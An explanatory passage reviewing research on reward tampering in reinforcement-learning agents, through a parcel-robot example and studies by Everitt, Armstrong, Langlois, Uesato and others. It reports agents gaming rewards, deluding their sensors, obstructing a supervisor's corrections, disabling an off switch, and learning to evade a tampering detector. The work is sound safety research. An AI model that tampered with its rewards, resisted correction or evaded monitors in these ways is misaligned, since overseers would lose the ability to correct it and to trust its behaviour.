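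A penalty for editing the program would also violate this assumption, but it would discourage tampering. According to the 2016 paper, punishing every self-modification is unnecessary because realistic agents already avoid the harmful ones. A general penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as making the code faster, and designers might find it hard to exempt only those.

Everitt and colleagues accept that all three assumptions may hold only partly in practice, and they recommend judging each case separately. A scoring program on a warehouse floor doesn't look very private, since the supervisor can read it and may treat the robot differently because of what the program contains.

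### Protecting the function or accepting corrections

In 2016, Everitt and his co-authors concluded that only realistic agents perform well when they can modify themselves. They listed the ignorant agent's value function among the faulty ones because the agent might damage itself without noticing. By 2021, Everitt and a different group of co-authors considered TI-ignoring agents a reasonable choice. They said designers have to decide whether it matters more that an agent protects its reward function from accidents, as a TI-considering agent does, or lets the user change that function, as a TI-ignoring agent does.

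The parcel robot faces this choice when its shortest route to the charging point passes close enough to the console to bump the keyboard. A TI-ignoring robot takes that route anyway, but a TI-considering robot takes a longer one if a bump might change the program and so the robot's later behaviour. However, if the supervisor is at the console to correct how the program treats mislabelled parcels, only the TI-considering robot has a reason to obstruct the supervisor.

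The 2016 paper had already listed resistance to correction as a drawback of realistic agents. It added that such an agent may remove useful parts of its own design. If designers make it explore by occasionally taking random actions, those actions usually lower its expected utility, so it may modify itself to stop exploring. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns more about what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning.

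Designers might also end up with one kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents. Its update is computed as if the agent will take the best-looking action next, even if something will make it act otherwise. Some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering agents.

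Neither design makes the agent seek out a correction. Everitt and colleagues describe another approach, direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximize the intended reward and treats information from the user as evidence about that reward. Suppose such an agent thinks the designers are equally likely to want rocks and no diamonds or diamonds and no rocks. Whatever it puts in the goal area, its expected reward is 0, because the two possibilities cancel out. If it asks the user first, it can get 2 per step in one case and 1 in the other, an average of 1.5. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible if it trusts the user's information.

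This agent depends heavily on its designers' account of how the user's information relates to the intended reward. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also have such a strong incentive to gather information that it forces the user to answer questions. A related design maximizes the reward function it predicts would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

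Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these designs with a TI-ignoring agent. The agent would plan for what it might learn about its task, but wouldn't try to prevent changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function. This would leave an ordinary TI-ignoring current-RF agent.

### Greater skill and the value of tampering

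Designers could also try to isolate or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

A standard robot's incentive to tamper grows with its skill. Successful tampering earns a reward of 990,000, and sorting earns 1,000. If a failed attempt earns nothing, a robot that succeeds once in a million attempts can expect a reward of about 1 per attempt, so sorting is much better. A robot that succeeds once in 64 attempts can expect about 15,500, which is more than sorting earns. To keep sorting the better option, the designers would have to add obstacles faster than the robot improved.

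A current-RF robot gives a successful edit a score of 0 if the robot then stays at the keyboard, so an attempt is worth 0 whether it succeeds once in a million times or every time. The robot could stand at an unlocked console, know exactly which keys to press, and still prefer to sort. Similarly, in the 2016 paper's model, a realistic agent can make practically any modification to itself at any time but makes no harmful ones.

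There is little experimental evidence. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on another version of the grid, in which movable words describe the reward function. The words initially rewarded diamonds, as intended, but the grid contained more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks counted instead. The current-RF agent left the word alone, so it received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

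This current-RF agent learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and it used whichever matched the current description instead of simulating the future. This was possible because the researchers knew in advance that only rocks and diamonds could affect the reward. They think most model-based algorithms could adopt current-RF optimization fairly easily, but that model-free algorithms may be harder to convert.

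Even an agent that perfectly optimizes its current reward function may tamper if it takes into account that the function could later be changed. Claim 2 rules out editing the function to collect more reward, but it doesn't rule out keeping the user away from the function, which is also tampering. Designers could leave such a robot alone with the console, but they would still have to make sure that it couldn't lock the supervisor out.

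## Where current-reward evaluation stops protecting a trained agent

A robot that scores the future with its current program gains nothing by editing that program, but it can still gain by feeding the program misleading readings. Suppose the program adds 1 whenever the scanner over a bin reads a label that belongs in that bin. The robot could spend ten steps hanging a copied label on a string in front of the scanner, where it swings in and out of view and registers ten times per step. Over 1,000 steps, this gives 9,900, compared with 1,000 for sorting. A current-RF robot runs today's program on the readings it predicts and also gets 9,900, because the program is unchanged.

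### The delusion box

Everitt and colleagues model this kind of input tampering in another version of their grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent and its reward function share a view of four tiles, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over that view. It earns the most by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Sharing the view discourages this a little, because an agent that covers its camera can't see where it is going. The parcel robot doesn't have this deterrent, because it doesn't use the scanner to find its way.

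*Model-based Utility Functions* describes Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's delusion box as a function that replaces each observation from the environment with another one. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists. If it exists, using it brings the maximum reward of 1 per step, so the plan to use it is worth at least P. Without using it, the agent averages some lower reward r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.9, that threshold is about 0.91, and an agent can come to assign a higher probability than that by exploring.

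In principle, a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input could prevent this. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in their grid, it could give a reward only if the agent steps up once, steps right once and then stops. But designers who know the right moves in that much detail could program them directly. Such a function also can't penalize an agent that has already replaced it, so it would have to be combined with a design such as current-RF optimization.

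### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

Hibbard's solution is to calculate reward from the agent's model of the world. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compares this to watching a film, which changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he also explains this way why he avoids methamphetamine, much as Turner argues from an agent's present aims.

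Many planning agents keep a belief state, a summary of everything they have observed and done, which they use to predict what comes next. Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into a reward function that takes this belief state as input. The parcel robot remembers hanging up the label, so it believes the bin is empty however many readings the scanner sends. The trick then scores 0, and sorting scores 1,000.

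Current-reward evaluation protects the robot only if its reward function scores beliefs about parcels. Everitt and Hutter separate the underlying state of the world from the agent's delusions about it. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state, but it has a strong incentive if its utility is the reward signal. If the robot's designers had rewarded the belief "the scanner has registered many labels", the robot would hang up the label after all.

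Belief-based rewards also make the agent's own world model a target for tampering. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a parcel is in the right bin as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function reads the first number. If retraining happens to swap the two positions, the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the function now rewards the robot for believing that it has put parcels in the wrong bin.

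According to Claim 8 in Everitt and colleagues' paper, a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It might resist further training, or make sure someone adjusts the reward function to match each new version of the model. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

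Claim 9's solution to input tampering works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. In a recurrent neural network, the belief state may be thousands of numbers, with no labels to show which ones represent a parcel being in the right bin. An agent could then game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues answer that the agent has no reason to scramble its model, so the relationship between the world and its beliefs remains stable and someone could learn to interpret it. Their answer resolves the problem only if someone does learn to interpret that relationship.

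The agent's beliefs must also contain the facts that matter. A model that learns by predicting observations need not represent the proper destination of a mislabelled parcel if that destination affects nothing the robot will ever see. Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but he thinks an agent without one would fail in simpler ways before wireheading became a problem.

### A child who can choose which parent to ask

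An agent with perfect beliefs will still do the wrong thing if its current reward function is wrong, as the TI-considering agent did when it collected rocks. The direct-learning and counterfactual designs address this by having the agent learn the intended function, but an agent might manipulate the learning process towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, and becoming a doctor gives 1 under the doctor function. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable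 process, no policy can change the expected reward function.

The child may even accept a guaranteed loss to rig the process. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking its father. Yet if both choices are judged by the same function, asking the father is better by 1, whichever function that is. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss if it plans optimally. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

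Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally gets a reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent reverses the rule, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

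The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one reveals the answer without changing it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that each unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible environments.

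Counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function is put in an envelope within the next hour can write that function itself. If it is instead told to maximize the function somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging the message does not change which function it must maximize.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and gave each reward function half weight if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received by walking straight to the mother. The table gives the returns of the learned policies.

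| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Return it assigns itself | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

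In the second row, the agent knows what its parents would say and avoids hearing it. A parcel robot that learns this way might avoid its supervisor for the same reason. But the comparison favours the counterfactual agent, because the researchers defined the correct reward function as the one the mother would name.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious drawback if they expect to make mistakes and want to correct them later.

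### What a network learns from a safe planner

The results about current-RF agents concern a planner that computes the sum in its definition. Everitt and colleagues focus "solely on outer alignment", so they do not address whether a trained network ends up pursuing the right objective.

Suppose engineers train one network to copy a standard planner and another to copy a current-RF planner, in a simulator that has a conveyor and bins but no console for editing the reward function. Both planners assign the same total to every plan there and make the same choices, so the two networks get identical training examples. With the same seed, they end up with identical weights. They then behave the same way if the engineers move them to a warehouse with a console, even if the two planners would choose differently there.

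An online discussion of wireheading began with a proposal that a cleaning robot should judge plans by its current value model, so that it wouldn't destroy the camera that detects trash. A commenter replied that ordinary reinforcement learning agents already plan with their current value function, and knew of no algorithm that predicts how an action would change the agent's own code and then judges the result with the new code. On this view, whether an agent tampers depends on the value its current value function assigns to tampering, and nothing prevents that value from being high. The commenter would bet that a value function built from the language model GPT-3 would rate "type this command and you will feel amazingly good" quite highly.

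The reply doesn't make current-RF optimization redundant. The parcel robot's scoring program gives 0 for standing at a keyboard, but the robot's value function may count the rewards that an edited program would deliver. An agent that plans by adding up predicted rewards can therefore choose to edit the program without judging anything by "the new code", because its predictions already include the effect of the edit. But the commenter is right that judging by current values doesn't by itself prevent tampering. A network that has come to value a high number on the display will make the edit because its current values favor it.

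### Rescoring an accidental edit

A planner that never chooses to tamper may still do it by accident. Suppose training episodes last 20 steps and the robot normally sorts one parcel per step, for a total reward of 20. In one episode, it sorts ten parcels, bumps the keyboard, which sets the reward to 1,000 per step, and stands there for the last ten steps. The log records a total reward of 10 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,010.

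If engineers train a policy network on this log with REINFORCE and a baseline of 20, the episode has an advantage of 9,990, so the update makes bumping the keyboard more likely. The planner's indifference to the edit doesn't prevent this, because the learning algorithm uses the rewards that the console recorded. To avoid reinforcing the bump, the engineers have to rescore the logged states with the program from before the accident. The episode then scores 10, its advantage is −10, and the update makes the bump less likely.

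| Program that scores the log | Episode with the accident | Ordinary episode | Advantage of the accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whichever program was running at each step | 10,010 | 20 | 9,990 |
| The program from before the accident | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| The edited program | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The last row shows that the engineers can't use the program that is current when they train, because it gives every episode the same total and the robot learns nothing. They need a copy of the earlier program, a log that records states as well as rewards, and some way of knowing when the edit happened. Rescoring also fails against the label on a string, since the earlier program would accept the false readings again.

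The pseudocode in Everitt and colleagues' appendix contains no rescoring step because the current-RF agents use only rewards that they calculate themselves for predicted states. An inflated reward in a log therefore never enters their calculations.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes current-RF optimization differently. In its description, the agent fits models of the environment and the reward function to observed data, then plans with both. The reward model would be fitted to the ten inflated rewards unless someone removed them. The planner might then predict a reward of 1,000 per step at the console and go there, even though it is scoring the future with its current reward model as intended.

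An accidental edit to the reward program affects even the planner in the pseudocode, because at the next step it reads the settings again and scores plans with the edited program. If that program gives 1,000 everywhere, all plans score the same and the robot has no reason to go back to sorting. If it gives 1,000 for every parcel stacked by the door, the robot starts stacking, and a TI-considering robot would also try to stop anyone from restoring the old program.

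### Which algorithms learn to get around a supervisor

Training can also teach an agent to resist interference. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what several algorithms learn when something, such as a supervisor who stops a robot, overrides the actions they choose. In their main test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

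Q-learning learned to choose reality and exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor caught it every time. Its average return works out to 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the action actually carried out next, learned to choose the simulation and exploit the flaw there, for an average of 0.6. An evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total reward, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Its average was 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an honest agent. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

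As its update rule suggests, Q-learning ignores the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prove that its estimates converge to the values for an environment without interference if the agent tries everything often enough. A variant called Virtual Sarsa, which samples the next action from the agent's own policy, behaves the same way. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two agents may be preferable despite their low returns, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

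Two further tests show the drawback of ignoring interference with an agent's actions. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disable it. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink the whisky, and the other two avoid it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores self-inflicted damage, unless designers treat the damage as part of the environment.

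These results cover changes to the agent's actions but not to its rewards. A Q-learning agent would leave the supervisor's off switch alone, so it is safe to interrupt. But if it accidentally edited the scoring program, it would update its Q-values with the inflated reward and could learn to tamper.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In most simulators, an agent cannot reach its own reward. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a 3D environment they built at DeepMind in which it can. The environment stores each reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can pick up. Moving one block falsifies only the next reward, while moving the other falsifies all later ones. Kumar and colleagues consider this a fair model of editing the reward function too, since the agent receives the same numbers whether it changes the function or its output.

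In the task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best strategy is to collect the small apples first. An agent that learned from the stored rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and ignored the blocks.

A third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and chose the action with the highest immediate advice. It collected apples when it was far from the blocks, but tampered by picking up a block when an apple brought it close to one. It had no reason to seek out a block, because walking across the room earned no immediate bonus. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect tampering to be more likely when the feedback mechanism is close to things the agent has to handle anyway, as when a task requires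 talking to the person who gives the feedback.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues used the same environment to test decoupled approval, a learning algorithm that should not reinforce tampering even when it happens. A supervisor scores the agent's actions for overall desirability, so the agent needs to consider only the score for its next action. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and the algorithm learns only from that score.

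Suppose the parcel robot sorts with probability 0.9 and presses a button with probability 0.1. The supervisor gives 1 for sorting and 0 for pressing the button, but a press adds 100 to whatever score comes back. If the robot asks about the action it takes, sorting gets 1 and pressing the button gets 100. If it draws the action it asks about and the action it takes independently, the extra 100 arrives one time in ten, regardless of which action it asked about. Asking about sorting then returns an average of 1 + 10 = 11 and asking about the button returns 0 + 10 = 10, so sorting leads by 1 however large the bonus is.

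The general proof for policy gradients is short. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's score for action k in state s, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because the robot draws its action and its question independently. One factor is the average of ∇ log π(k | s) over the policy's own choices, which is always 0, so the term is 0 and the bonus has no effect on the expected update.

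This arrangement also weakens the same-seed argument. A robot at the console can ask for the supervisor's opinion of typing, and the answer can change the robot's weights even if the robot has never typed.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if a stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The table gives their main results on the apple task. "Secure rewards" means the agent received its true rewards directly, not through the blocks.

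| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, rewards from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

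Most of the improvement came from having the agent consider only its next action. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two thirds with policy gradients. The last agent's 6% is probably close to the rate of accidental contact, because that agent gained nothing from moving the blocks.

The detector was a neural network that recognized tampering almost perfectly in an agent that had not trained against it. Once the detector's output became part of the reward, the agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each one a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

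Most agents in the experiments had only two training runs. The supervisor's scores came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the results don't show that people could give equally good scores. People might find decoupled questions particularly hard, because they would have to imagine the results of actions that the agent never took. The agents also learned from scratch in a game-like world, whereas a language model may already have learned about reward from its training texts.

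The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every answer, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues admit is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions. If the robot edits the console to return 1,000 whenever it asks about editing the console, only questions about editing get the extra reward, and training reinforces the edit. They suspect, but don't prove, that decoupling would still help as long as the agent rarely chooses such actions. They also leave open whether an agent might tamper after deployment even if well-designed checks had prevented it from tampering throughout training.
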